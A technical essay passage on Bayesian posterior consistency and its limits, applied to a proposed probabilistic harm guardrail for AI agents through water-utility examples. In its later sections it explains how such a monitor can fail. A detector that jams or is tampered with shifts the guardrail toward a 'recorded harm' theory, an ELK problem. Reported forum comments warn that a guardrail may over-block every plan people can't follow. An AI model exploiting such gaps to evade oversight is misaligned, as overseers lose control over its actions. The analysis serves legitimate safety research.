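| 20 seconds | 0.32% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3.5 billion |

If a delay of more than ten seconds damages the pipe, about 56 runs in every thousand end in damage, but the chance is about one in a million under the company's posterior.

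*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) describes how Freedman's prior keeps the posterior from concentrating on the truth. The prior puts all its weight on two sequences of theories, one approaching the true distribution and the other approaching a wrong one. As data accumulate, the posterior weight moves further along each sequence. But Freedman makes the prior weights along the first sequence shrink so fast that, however much the data favour its theories, the second sequence always has more posterior weight.

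A simpler prior, similar to one that Freedman used in 1965, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. For each positive whole number m, one capped theory has the true probabilities for delays up to m seconds, rescaled to add up to 1, and gives longer delays probability 0. Its prior weight is 10 to the power −2ᵐ, which is 0.01 for m = 1, 0.0001 for m = 2 and 0.00000001 for m = 3. The remaining weight, about 99 per cent, goes to the theory with parameter 3/4. The capped theories come arbitrarily close to the truth as m grows, so the prior surrounds it.

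Suppose that 100 delays add up to 400 seconds and that the longest is 18 seconds, which is a typical record. The truth makes these data 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, times as probable as the theory with parameter 3/4 does. But the 18-second delay rules out every theory with a cap below 18. Of the capped theories that remain, the one with a cap of exactly 18 has the largest prior weight, and that weight is 10 to the power −262,144, which a factor of 10⁹⁵ is far too small to offset. More data don't help, because longer delays keep turning up and ruling out the capped theory with the most remaining weight. After n delays, the evidence against the 3/4 theory is about 0.95n powers of ten, while the prior handicap of the surviving capped theories is roughly n to the power 2.4 powers of ten.

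The weighted rule and the set rule both fail here. They choose the 3/4 theory and keep reporting a probability of about one in a million for a delay of more than ten seconds. An engineer who ignored the prior and counted six such delays in 100 runs would get a Clopper–Pearson bound of 11.5 per cent.

If the same capped theories instead share half of the prior in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the posterior concentrates on the truth. The theory with a cap of 18 then starts at 1 in 524,288, but the factor of 10⁹⁵ easily makes up for that. Both priors surround the truth and differ only in how much weight they give to theories that allow long delays. Freedman attributed the failure to a prior with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

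He also had a remedy for whole-number data, which builds the prior by breaking up a stick of length 1. A random fraction of the stick becomes the probability of a 1-second delay, a random fraction of the rest becomes the probability of a 2-second delay, and so on. If the breaks are independent, can fall anywhere and don't become too small too fast, the posterior concentrates on the truth, whatever it is. The company could even set its prior for the first thirty seconds however its engineers like, and use the stick only for longer delays.

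### Would anyone use such a prior?

In 1965 Freedman proved that failure is typical in a topological sense, although his own examples look contrived and he needed to know the truth to build the 1963 prior. The pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior concentrates on the truth form a "meagre" set, the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. Many Bayesians were unmoved, and Diaconis and Freedman report their reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that."

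They replied with an example that used a prior a practising statistician had proposed. A gauge shows the true pressure plus an error, and the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior on this distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over all distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some smooth error distributions with three peaks, the estimated pressure does not converge to the true value. At large sample sizes it is about equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, although the average of the readings would converge to the true pressure.

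This happens because the calculation treats the errors as if they followed the Cauchy curve. In the idealised case where every error is +a or −a, in units of the curve's width, the best Cauchy fit is off by √(a² − 1) when a is more than 1, or about 1.7 when a is 2. The estimate does converge if the error distribution has a single, well-behaved peak.

In the published discussion of Diaconis and Freedman, Andrew Barron blamed the failure on the Dirichlet prior, which he called a poor choice because it makes the data exponentially less probable than they would be as independent draws from any fixed density. The criticism is fair, but statisticians had to learn it from the failure. Diaconis and Freedman objected to priors chosen for mathematical convenience, since with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They did not object to Bayesian inference by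 someone who really holds a precise prior.

The mistake still happens forty years later. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a case that Linero came across as a reviewer. A Dirichlet process has a best guess H at the distribution and a strength α, the number of observations the guess counts as. After N observations, the guess has weight α/(α + N) in the estimate, and the observed frequencies have the rest. If α is fixed, the weight on the guess goes to zero as N grows. An analyst who doesn't know how much to trust the guess might also put a prior on α and learn it from the data.

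The trouble is that distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process produce repeated values, and precise leakage readings never repeat. The model can explain the lack of repeats only by a large α, so α grows along with the data. What happens next depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off for large values:

- With a half-normal prior, which falls off fast, the posterior concentrates on the truth.
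- With an exponential prior of rate 1, α settles at about 0.47 × N, and the posterior at a mixture of 68 per cent truth and 32 per cent guess.
- With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, the posterior goes back to the guess and ignores the data altogether.

If a dangerous leakage reading has a probability of 10 per cent under the true distribution and 1 per cent under the company's guess, the exponential prior leads to a reported probability of 7.1 per cent, however many readings arrive. All three priors look harmless, and an analyst might choose the half-Cauchy to express ignorance about α.

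Posterior inconsistency is mostly not a practical concern for classes with a fixed number of parameters. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) proves that inconsistency there requires theories with pathological oscillations that exactly match the true distribution, and gives an example in which the modeller would have to know the truth and build it into the model adversarially. No such reassurance exists for infinitely many parameters. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies prediction from an infinite sequence of yes-or-no features. One prior, a mixture of normal priors on theories that use only the first k features, is consistent for every true function. Replacing the normal priors with flat ones usually makes the posterior inconsistent.

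The company can test its prior before relying on it. Diaconis and Freedman suggest inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each and checking whether it is sensible. A single invented record with a few long delays would have exposed the problem with the capped prior. But the test can only find problems that show up with the invented data, and in a class with infinitely many parameters nobody can try every possible data set.

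### Schwartz's theorem

Kleijn thinks that Freedman's results show only that a condition on the prior is missing. Lorraine Schwartz published one in 1965, the same year as Freedman's result on meagre sets. Her theorem is about i.i.d. data and any chosen neighbourhood of the truth. The posterior weight of the neighbourhood tends to 1, with probability 1, if two conditions hold:

- **Prior mass.** For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive weight to the theories whose KL divergence from the truth is less than δ.
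- **Tests.** Some statistical test tells the truth from the theories outside the neighbourhood. As the sample grows, its chance of wrongly rejecting the truth tends to zero, and so does its largest chance of wrongly accepting the truth when any of the outside theories generated the data.

Let B be the average, over the whole prior, of the theories' likelihood ratios against the truth, and let A be the part of that average contributed by theories outside the neighbourhood. The proof compares A with B because the posterior weight outside the neighbourhood is A/B.

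The prior-mass condition keeps B from shrinking too fast. A theory with a divergence below δ loses less than δ of log-likelihood per observation on average, so its ratio eventually stays above e^(−2δn). Since such theories together have positive prior weight, B also eventually stays above e^(−2δn).

The tests make A small. Splitting the data into blocks and taking a majority vote turns any test that works into one whose error probabilities are at most e^(−bn) for some b > 0. When the truth generates the data, this test accepts the truth on nearly all records. If we count only the records where it accepts, the expected likelihood ratio of an outside theory equals the probability that this theory would itself produce one of them, which is at most e^(−bn). So A falls at about the rate b, while B falls no faster than 2δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, we can choose it below b/2, and then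 A/B goes to zero.

In the relief valve example, the tests exist because the company can count how often each delay occurs, but the prior-mass condition fails. Every capped theory gives probability zero to delays that do happen, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The 3/4 theory has a divergence of 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, so no theory with prior weight has a smaller divergence than that. Under the milder weights, the capped theories still have infinite divergence, yet the posterior concentrates on the truth, so Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

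For readings on a continuous scale, the kind of neighbourhood matters. Simple frequency tests only show that the averages of smooth functions of the readings are right. A bound on harm needs the probability of every event to be nearly right, and tests for this exist only if the class is not too complex. In 1988, Barron found an example in which the prior-mass condition holds and the smooth averages converge, but the posterior stays away from the truth in Hellinger distance. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) describes it as the only known example of its kind. Kleijn calls this sort of failure "data tracking", because irregular theories match the sample by luck. In the case of a countable list, the rivals that spread their probability over random halves of the valves had the same advantage.

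### How fast the posterior concentrates

Schwartz's theorem has no rate. Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart supplied one in 2000, and Xing (2008), in *Convergence Rates of Nonparametric Posterior Distributions*, later weakened their conditions. Let εₙ be a distance that shrinks to zero slowly enough for nεₙ² to go to infinity. Apart from constants, they require the following:

- The prior weight of the theories within about εₙ of the truth is at least e^(−Cnεₙ²). Closeness here means that both the average and the mean square of the log-likelihood difference are below εₙ².
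- Some part of the class, which may grow with n, is simple enough for e^(nεₙ²) Hellinger balls of radius εₙ to cover it.
- The prior weight of the rest of the class is at most e^(−(C+4)nεₙ²).

Then the posterior weight of all theories farther than a constant multiple of εₙ from the truth tends to zero. The complexity condition allows e^(nεₙ²) balls because n observations can rule out a ball at distance Mεₙ with error probability about e^(−M²nεₙ²), up to a constant in the exponent. For large M, this probability is small enough to rule out all the balls at once.

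For curves, the covering condition sets the speed. Consider functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives, where s measures how smooth they are. The logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover them grows like ε^(−d/s). Setting this equal to nε² gives

εₙ = n^(−s/(2s + d)).

The next table sets all constants to 1, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

| Class | Distance after a million runs | Runs for a distance of 0.1 | Runs for a distance of 0.01 |
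|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| s = 2, d = 1 | 0.004 | 300 | 100,000 |
| s = 2, d = 20 | 0.3 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| s = 20, d = 20 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 million |

If leakage depends only on pressure, learning a flexible curve takes little more data than learning a single parameter. If it depends on twenty things, such as temperature, the age of the joints and the settings of several valves, the posterior is about as far from the truth after a million runs as it was at the start. The company could still learn the true function if it were much smoother, but it can't check from the data that the function has twenty derivatives.

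A posterior can concentrate at the best possible rate even when the prior doesn't use the true smoothness of the signal. In *On Adaptive Posterior Concentration Rates*, Hoffmann, Rousseau and Schmidt-Hieber (2015) construct such a prior for a noisy one-dimensional signal by expanding the signal in wavelets and setting most of the coefficients to zero. For every smoothness s in a given range, the posterior concentrates at the rate (n/log n)^(−s/(2s+1)), which is the best possible when error is measured by the largest error at any point. With the same prior, the average squared error is larger than the best possible by a logarithmic factor.

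The flexible models in use today are mostly neural networks, and nobody can write down the prior weights that a trained network implies. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, get round this with a stand-in. They use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as priors for repairing damaged pictures. For the mathematics they replace the generator with a mixture of M bell-shaped clusters, each centred on a clean image. They assume that no cluster has more than C times the prior weight of another, and that the best-fitting cluster beats the runner-up by at least δ for each measured value, such as a pixel. With m measured values, the posterior weight of all the other clusters is then at most

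C × M × e^(−δm).

With a million clusters, C = 10 and δ = 0.01, this falls below 5 per cent at about 1,900 measured values. In their experiments, a generator trained on bedrooms could reconstruct faces if enough of the picture was visible. When a large block was missing, the result depended on the prior.

This result shows concentration within a single picture, whose pixels depend on each other, so it doesn't give a rate in the number of i.i.d. observations. The bound on the weight ratio also excludes priors like Freedman's by assumption, because the weights of the capped theories differ by unbounded factors. It is unknown whether a real network satisfies this bound. The result makes it plausible that a mismatched neural prior does little harm where data are plentiful, but a guardrail would need this guaranteed for its own model.

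### From concentration to a harm bound

Concentration doesn't by itself give the guardrail an upper bound. An ordinary credible bound can't be relied on either, because the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which made such bounds reliable for a fixed number of parameters, does not in general extend to infinitely many. Kleijn instead starts with a set of theories that holds all but a fraction of order e^(−C′nεₙ²) of the posterior weight, where C′ is larger than the constant C in the prior-mass condition, and adds every theory within a Hellinger distance of εₙ of the set. The probability that the enlarged set contains the truth then tends to 1.

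The company could therefore report the highest harm probability in the enlarged set. With enough data, this is very likely to be an upper bound on the true harm probability. To compute it, the company needs a valid εₙ, which depends on a smoothness that the company has to assume.

How tight is the bound in a particular context? Suppose a theory is within a total variation distance ε of the truth, so that it gets the probability of every event right to within ε. Let q be the frequency of the context in the data. The harm probability in that context is the probability of the context and the harm together, divided by q. The theory can get each of these two numbers wrong by ε, and each error shifts the ratio by at most ε/q, so the theory can misjudge the harm by up to

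2ε/q.

The two errors can't both be as large as possible at once, and a more careful calculation gives ε/q. If a cold night with the pressure at 7 bar accounts for one run in 1,000, a theory with ε = 0.001 can assign probability 0 to a burst in that context when the true probability is 1. The theory's overall probability of a burst is still within a tenth of a percentage point of the true value.

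The rate theorem controls the Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive to rare events. If ε is a Hellinger distance, the error in the harm probability is at most ε × √(2/q). The next table uses this better bound to show roughly how many runs guarantee the harm probability to within 10 percentage points, again with all constants set to 1. For comparison, the last column shows how many runs the company would need to see the context 100 times, if it instead estimated the harm probability by counting harms in that context.

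| Context occurs in | s = 2, d = 1 | s = 2, d = 20 | Counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 750 | 6 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| 1 run in 100 | 240,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 75 million | 6 × 10³⁷ | 1 million |

Counting does better in every row because the guarantee for the flexible class must allow for all of a theory's error being in this one context. Theories are useful when harms are too rare or too severe to estimate by counting, but then the company must assume more than smoothness about how one context resembles another.

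For any context that keeps occurring, the margin goes to zero and the bound approaches the true value. But at a given sample size, the margin is at least 100 percentage points when q is below 2ε², so the guarantee is uninformative. After a million runs, this happens for contexts rarer than about 1 in 32,000 if d = 1, and rarer than 1 in 5 if d = 20. An agent that searches for cheaper ways to run the main will often propose settings that operators seldom use, where q is small. If operators have never used a setting, q is zero and the margin stays infinite however many runs there are.

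## Rival theories that fit the data equally well but disagree about harm

If operators have never run the main at 7 bar, two theories can agree on every reading the company has taken and still disagree about what would happen at 7 bar. More readings at 5 bar can't show which theory is right. The 2025 theorem rules out this situation by assuming that all theories in the class are distinct as distributions over observations.

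Miller's proof of Doob's theorem assumes that different theories give the data different distributions, because even an infinite record reveals only the distribution that generated it. If two theories share that distribution, the record can narrow the choice to those two but can't show which is true. In this section, the true theory is the one of the two that also gives the correct probability of harm.

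### Odds that never move

Suppose the company has lost the installation records for one old main. The pipe is either cast iron, which is brittle, or ductile iron, which is tougher. Both theories give every leakage reading at 5 bar the same probability, but the chance of a burst at 7 bar is 0.3 for cast iron and 0.1 for ductile iron. The pipe is in fact cast iron. Most mains of that age in the district are ductile, so the company gives the cast iron theory a prior weight of 0.2 and the ductile iron theory 0.8.

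Each reading multiplies the posterior odds by 1, so they are still 1 to 4 after a million readings. The products of weight and harm stay at 0.06 for cast iron and 0.08 for ductile iron, so the weighted rule gives 0.1 at every sample size. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 will always let the agent raise the pressure.

The set rule ranks ductile iron first and cast iron second, and cast iron's share is 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the cut-off α is at most 0.2, cast iron is in the set and the rule gives 0.3 from the first day. If α is higher, the rule always gives 0.1.

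Bengio, Cohen and colleagues drop the requirement that theories be distinct when they introduce the set rule. They assign weights to labels, so two labels can have the same distribution. Their guarantee based on Ville's inequality therefore covers this pair, but it is loose. With α = 0.1, it ensures only about a 50 per cent chance that cast iron stays in the set. The actual chance is 100 per cent, because no record can change the odds.

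A small cut-off can still be too large if there are many such rivals. Suppose 50 theories fit the data equally well and have equal prior weights. The theory in position k has a share of 1/k, so with α = 0.025 the rule keeps 40 theories and drops ten. Which ten it drops depends on how the company breaks ties, and if the true theory is among them, no later reading will restore it.

The weighted rule's error depends on how low the rival's harm probability is. The next table varies that probability while keeping the same weights and a true harm probability of 0.3.

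| Rival's harm probability | Rival's weight × harm | Weighted rule | Set rule (α = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A rival that assigns a very low probability to harm does not lower the bound, because the product of its weight and that probability is too small for the rule to pick it. The worst rivals are those with harm probabilities just above 0.075, a quarter of the true value. In the three-theory case, understating harm by a factor of k required a rival with k times the true theory's weight. Here the prior fixes that ratio at 4, and more data does not change it.

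### No rule can be both safe and tight

If the pipe were ductile, the readings would be the same. A rule that uses only the readings, the class and the prior must therefore give the same report for both pipes. To be safe for cast iron, it has to report at least 0.3, which overstates the harm for ductile iron at least threefold, however long the company waits. The set rule's bound holds in both cases, but it never converges to the true value if the pipe is ductile.

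The company could make the theorem apply by merging the two theories. Under the 2025 paper's definition, a theory is only a distribution over observations, and harm probabilities are specified separately. Cast iron and ductile iron therefore count as one theory, which needs one harm probability. All the theories in the class are then distinct, so the proof holds. If the company uses the average weighted by the prior, 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, the theorem guarantees a report of at least 0.14, which is less than half the true value of 0.3.

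### What the data can still teach

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't determine its value. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives Philip Dawid's definition, in which part of a model is non-identifiable if the likelihood does not depend on it. The data can still change beliefs about that part if the prior connects it to something the data do reveal.

For example, suppose cast iron mains leak heavily more often than ductile iron ones. The company splits its prior four ways: 0.15 for cast iron with heavy leakage, 0.05 for cast iron with light leakage, 0.2 for ductile iron with heavy leakage and 0.6 for ductile iron with light leakage. The readings then show heavy leakage, which rules out the two light-leakage theories and raises the weight of cast iron from 0.2 to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. The weighted rule now picks cast iron and reports 0.3.

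But the odds between the two heavy theories are 3 to 4 both before the first reading and after the last. The whole improvement came from the engineers' beliefs about iron and leaks, and if those beliefs were wrong, no leakage reading will correct them. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that this kind of uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data unless the prior adds restrictive assumptions.

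### Harm that nobody records

In the simplest case, rival theories can disagree about harm because the data don't record it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compute the probability that an action causes harm by multiplying the probability of each state that could follow by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adding the results. They allow for data that contain the states but not whether they were harmful. The second probability then has to come from elsewhere, such as a language model that encodes human preferences, "perhaps unreliably".

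Suppose a valve change in a water main has a 50 per cent chance of causing a brief drop in pressure, which can draw dirty groundwater in through the pipe joints. Sensors log the drop, but the water company never learns who falls ill afterwards. Under one theory, the chance of illness after a drop is 60 per cent, and under another it is 20 per cent. The probability that a valve change causes harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under the first theory and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 under the second. No amount of sensor data can show which theory is right, because both give the same probability of a drop.

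Theories can also fit the data equally well but disagree about what "harm" means. Whether a day of cloudy but drinkable water counts as harm depends on what people want, and pressure readings provide no evidence about that.

### Settings that nobody tries

In the i.i.d. case, a theory is a distribution over whole transitions, so it also covers how the controller behaves. The probability of a burst at 7 bar is then the joint probability of a burst and 7 bar, divided by the probability of 7 bar. If the controller never goes to 7 bar, this is zero divided by zero. A footnote in the 2025 paper restricts the transition probabilities to state-action pairs that have non-zero probability under the theory.

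The true theory, taken as a distribution, does not include a harm probability for the action the guardrail must judge. Someone has to add one, and versions of the theory that add different probabilities are still the same distribution.

Preferring theories that give 7 bar some probability doesn't help. A theory in which the controller uses 7 bar with probability 1 in 1,000 on each run does define the probability of a burst at that pressure. But after 10,000 runs without 7 bar, the data are about 22,000 times less probable under that theory than under an otherwise identical one that gives 7 bar probability zero. The posterior therefore moves towards theories that don't define a burst probability at 7 bar.

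The company could find out by running the main at 7 bar. With prior odds of 1 to 4 and burst rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.154 per run, and the formula from the three-theory case gives an average of about 28 runs until the true theory has a weight of 95 per cent. About eight of those runs would end in a burst. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want guarantees that don't depend on harmful exploration, so they hope to avoid this kind of learning. Their list of open problems includes the idea of a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent. An operator who already knows that a main can take 7 bar could provide the missing runs, but nobody should run a main at 7 bar if it can't take it.

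### Seeing a valve move and moving it

Even a record that contains the right events can be ambiguous if the company only observed them and didn't intervene. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. A causal model specifies which variables directly cause which others, and several causal models can fit infinite observational data if the data don't cover all possible interventions. The causal graphs that can't be distinguished using a given distribution form a Markov equivalence class. In his February 2024 post, Bengio gave this ambiguity as a reason for keeping many hypotheses.

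Suppose that, in suitable units, a valve's position has variance 1, the pressure in the main has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. In one model, the valve drives the pressure, which equals the valve position plus noise of variance 1. In another, the pressure pushes the valve, whose position is half the pressure plus noise of variance 1/2. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two models give exactly the same joint distribution. Suppose also that the main is in danger when the pressure is more than 3 units above normal.

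| Situation | Danger if the valve drives the pressure | Danger if the pressure drives the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Valve happens to be at +2 in the records | 16% | 16% |
| Agent sets the valve to +2 | 16% | 1.7% |
| Agent holds the valve at 0 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The theories make different predictions only when the agent itself moves the valve. The context still looks well covered, because the records include many moments with the valve near +2.

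Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, prove that if one variable causes the other in this two-variable setting, and the strength of the effect and the amounts of noise are unknown, the posterior weight of the true direction converges to a constant below 1. The constant depends on the prior density under each direction at the parameter values that match the data, and it need not be one half. They point out that betting on whichever direction ends up ahead doesn't work, because an observer who doesn't know the true parameters can't tell which way the priors have tilted the result. With the standard prior for such models, the two directions end up with equal weight.

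Lungu and colleagues show that once the data include a share of interventional samples, the weight on the true causal direction approaches 1 exponentially fast. The valve example shows that the intervention does not have to be dangerous. Suppose the valve drives the pressure and the prior odds are again 1 to 4 against that. Setting the valve to +2 raises the probability of the true theory to 95 per cent in about four runs on average, with a 16 per cent risk of harm in each run. Holding the valve at 0 takes about 45 runs, but each is no riskier than ordinary operation under either theory. This works because holding the valve still halves the variance of the pressure if the valve is the cause and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

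To notice that the variance has halved, the company must know the ordinary variance, which it learns by passive observation. Lungu and colleagues similarly find that passive observations remain useful in their model, even if the experimenter is already intervening on the cause, when the interventions are cautious and the signal is only moderately strong. This seems the most hopeful of the cases for an AI guardrail, because a clever experiment can sometimes replace a dangerous one. However, a safe experiment may not exist, and if one does, the company has to think of it.

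### Actual harm and recorded harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give their own example, which is harder to avoid. One theory treats the harm variable as meaning that harm has occurred, and another treats it as meaning that harm has been *recorded*. The theories otherwise make the same predictions. As long as the recording works, they are the same distribution, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds. Perfect records are therefore no evidence that the system has learned the right concept.

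When the recording fails, the odds shift against the theory of actual harm, the one people wanted, because the data come from the recording process and the theory of recorded harm predicts them better. Suppose the company's burst detector jams one night, and the log shows no burst although the flow has tripled. If that entry is 100 times as probable under the theory of recorded harm, the odds for the theory of actual harm fall from 1:4 to 1:400, and its weight drops from 0.2 to about 0.0025. The set rule with α = 0.025 then discards that theory. Bengio's 2024 post assumes that the data are genuine and "not consistently erroneous", which rules out a detector that stays jammed.

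The set rule's guarantee holds only until the first failure. Until then the data follow both theories, so the usual guarantee applies to whichever has the smaller prior weight, and the other stays in the set as well. With a probability that approaches 1 as α goes to zero, both theories are in the set at every moment up to the first failure. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the recorder as harmful, a guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with it. The guarantee requires that someone gave the theory of actual harm a prior weight and worked out its harm probabilities.

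The weighted rule handles complete tampering well. If an action would disable the detector entirely, the theory of recorded harm gives it a harm probability of 0, so that theory's weighted probability is also 0 and the rule picks the theory of actual harm. The rule handles partial tampering less well. With the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it reports a harm probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3 for an action that hides two thirds of the bursts.

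### The hard part

AI alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the name and describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that makes the camera still show the diamond after it is gone. The people want to train a second model, a reporter, to answer questions about what happened, but they can train it only on cases they understand.

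Two reporters fit those cases perfectly, so they have the same training loss. One translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If the people labelling the cases ever make a mistake, training favours the reporter that copies it, just as a jammed detector favours the theory of recorded harm.

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 paper, agreed when he announced the preprint that getting the oracle is the hard part. He said it would require advances that include solving ELK to get the harm estimates, and he thought Bengio would probably agree.

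The Bayesian approach has a partial answer to this, which commenters debated in the forum discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*. One wrote that almost all the interesting work is in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm. Another replied that Bengio's proposal need not find the single right notion of harm. It could keep a range of notions wide enough to include both the right one and "what a human would think is harmful", and reject a plan if any of them predicts a bad outcome.

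The calculation for the old main supports the reply, since the set rule gives the correct 0.3 even when the pipe's material is unknown. It also supports the main objection, which is paralysis. The first commenter expected a hypothesis such as "predict harm whenever a human wouldn't understand what's going on" to have a fair amount of weight. Data from situations that people understand will never reduce that weight relative to the true hypothesis, so the guardrail would keep blocking every plan that people can't follow.

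According to a further comment in the same discussion, if the AI does nothing useful, its programmer will probably turn down the caution until it does. For the set rule, that means raising α. In the cast iron example, the reported harm stays at 0.3 until α passes 0.2, then drops straight to 0.1.

### What the 2026 requirements assume

The 2026 LawZero paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues adds two requirements that bear on indistinguishable theories. The first is that the data be informative, which the paper states in terms of mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. As the dataset grows, the information it carries about which causal model is correct must approach the information that all observable variables carry together. A variable is observable if it has some chance of appearing in the data, or if it follows from variables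 that do.

This is a strong assumption about data collection. If there is some chance that the dataset will one day include a burst at 7 bar, the company has to assume that the data will eventually reveal as much about the causes of bursts as such observations could. But the assumption doesn't require the data to reveal anything that observations can't. The company's uncertainty about the old main, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, is 0.72 bits. If no observable variable depends on the material, the observable variables carry none of those 0.72 bits, so a dataset that carries none of them fully meets the requirement. The paper classes the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and for these the best one can generally do is infer a probability.

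The other requirement is that every future variable has a past variable with the identical causal mechanism. This formalises the idea that causal laws don't change over time. It excludes rivals such as the theory that the main behaves normally until next January and then bursts at any pressure. Such a theory fits all past data as well as the truth does, so only an assumption can exclude it.

Even if past and future cases share a mechanism, past data do not show what it does under conditions that never arose. If a single law links pressure to bursts and the company has only operated at 5 bar, a law that gives 0.3 at 7 bar and one that gives 0.1 can fit the past data equally well. The relevant past variable may also be one that nobody observed.

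Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that their framework can't distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds from the reverse, and no guardrail needs to. They also acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", although their design treats "the detector reported no burst" and "there was no burst" as separate statements, so a user can at least ask whether there was a burst. Their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, so in the cast iron example, a network that reproduced the posterior average perfectly would give 0.14 for a pipe that bursts three times in ten.

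## A class that does not contain the true theory

In the cast iron example, the true theory was on the company's list with a fifth of the prior weight. Often the true theory is not on the list because nobody thought of it. The 2025 theorem then gives no guarantee, although the posterior weights still add up to 1 and may favor one theory just as strongly.

### Two wrong theories, equally far from the truth

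Remark B.1 in the paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describes a case in which the posterior never settles. In a version of this case set at a water company, engineers test a prototype controller that they think has either a serious fault, with incidents in 80 per cent of runs, or a minor one, with incidents in 20 per cent. They give each theory half of the prior weight. The true rate is 50 per cent, which has no prior weight and so can never gain posterior weight.

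Each incident multiplies the odds of the 80 per cent theory by 4, and each clean run divides them by 4. At the true rate both outcomes are equally likely, so the log odds move up or down by 1.39 with no drift. After 100 runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that the numbers of incidents and clean runs differ by ten or more, which gives odds of at least a million to one for one theory over the other.

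| Runs | One theory has over 99% of the weight | Weighted rule reports 20% | Set rule (α = 0.025) reports 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 46% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 49% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 49.6% | 49% |

Most of the time, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one theory, which is false because the class doesn't contain the true one. With probability 1, each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1, and arbitrarily close to 0, infinitely many times. These swings get slower over time. The same theory has about a one in five chance of having the most weight at every run from the 1,000th to the 10,000th, so a company can't take a stable leader as a sign that its class contains the true theory.

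### One nearest theory

Suppose the engineers' two theories are 40 and 80 per cent, again with equal weights, and the true rate is still 50 per cent. An incident halves the odds of the 40 per cent theory and a clean run triples them, so its log odds rise by 0.203 per run on average. After 100 runs with 50 incidents, the odds in its favour are about 640 million to one.

The weighted rule reports 40 per cent as soon as those odds pass 2. Its bound is too low in 62 per cent of records after 10 runs, 94 per cent after 50 and 98 per cent after 100. With probability 1, the bound is too low from some run onward, and the same is true of the set rule. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, the bound eventually becomes valid as data accumulate.

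The true distribution cancels out of the odds between two theories, so each observation changes their log odds on average by the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. The divergence is 0.020 for the 40 per cent theory and 0.223 for the 80 per cent theory. By the law of large numbers, all the weight in a finite class therefore moves to the theory with the smallest divergence, or to several if they tie.

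Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this in general. He used the term "asymptotic carrier" for the set on which the posterior ends up, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges within that set. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions under which it settles on a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to classes with infinitely many parameters. If the nearest theory has a finite KL divergence from the truth, and versions of the earlier prior-weight and complexity conditions hold, the posterior concentrates around that theory at a rate determined by those two conditions.

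These conditions matter because prior weight near the nearest theory is not always enough for the posterior to concentrate. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples. Some infinite lists have no nearest theory. If the company lists 40, 45, 47.5 per cent and so on, each entry is closer to 50 per cent than the one before, so none is the nearest.

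Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that their concentration result can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the set of nearest theories. This is right for a finite class, but an infinite class needs extra conditions like those above. The harm bound also changes. With a single nearest theory, the reported value is eventually at least the harm probability under that theory. For the prototype, this guarantees a reported value of at least 40 per cent, which could still understate the true rate of 50 per cent.

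### Near in KL divergence, wrong about harm

KL divergence does not take into account which direction of error is safer. If the true failure rate is 50 per cent, theories of 40 and 60 per cent are equally near to it, and replacing 60 with 61 makes the posterior concentrate on 40. A cautious engineer would choose the higher rate in both cases.

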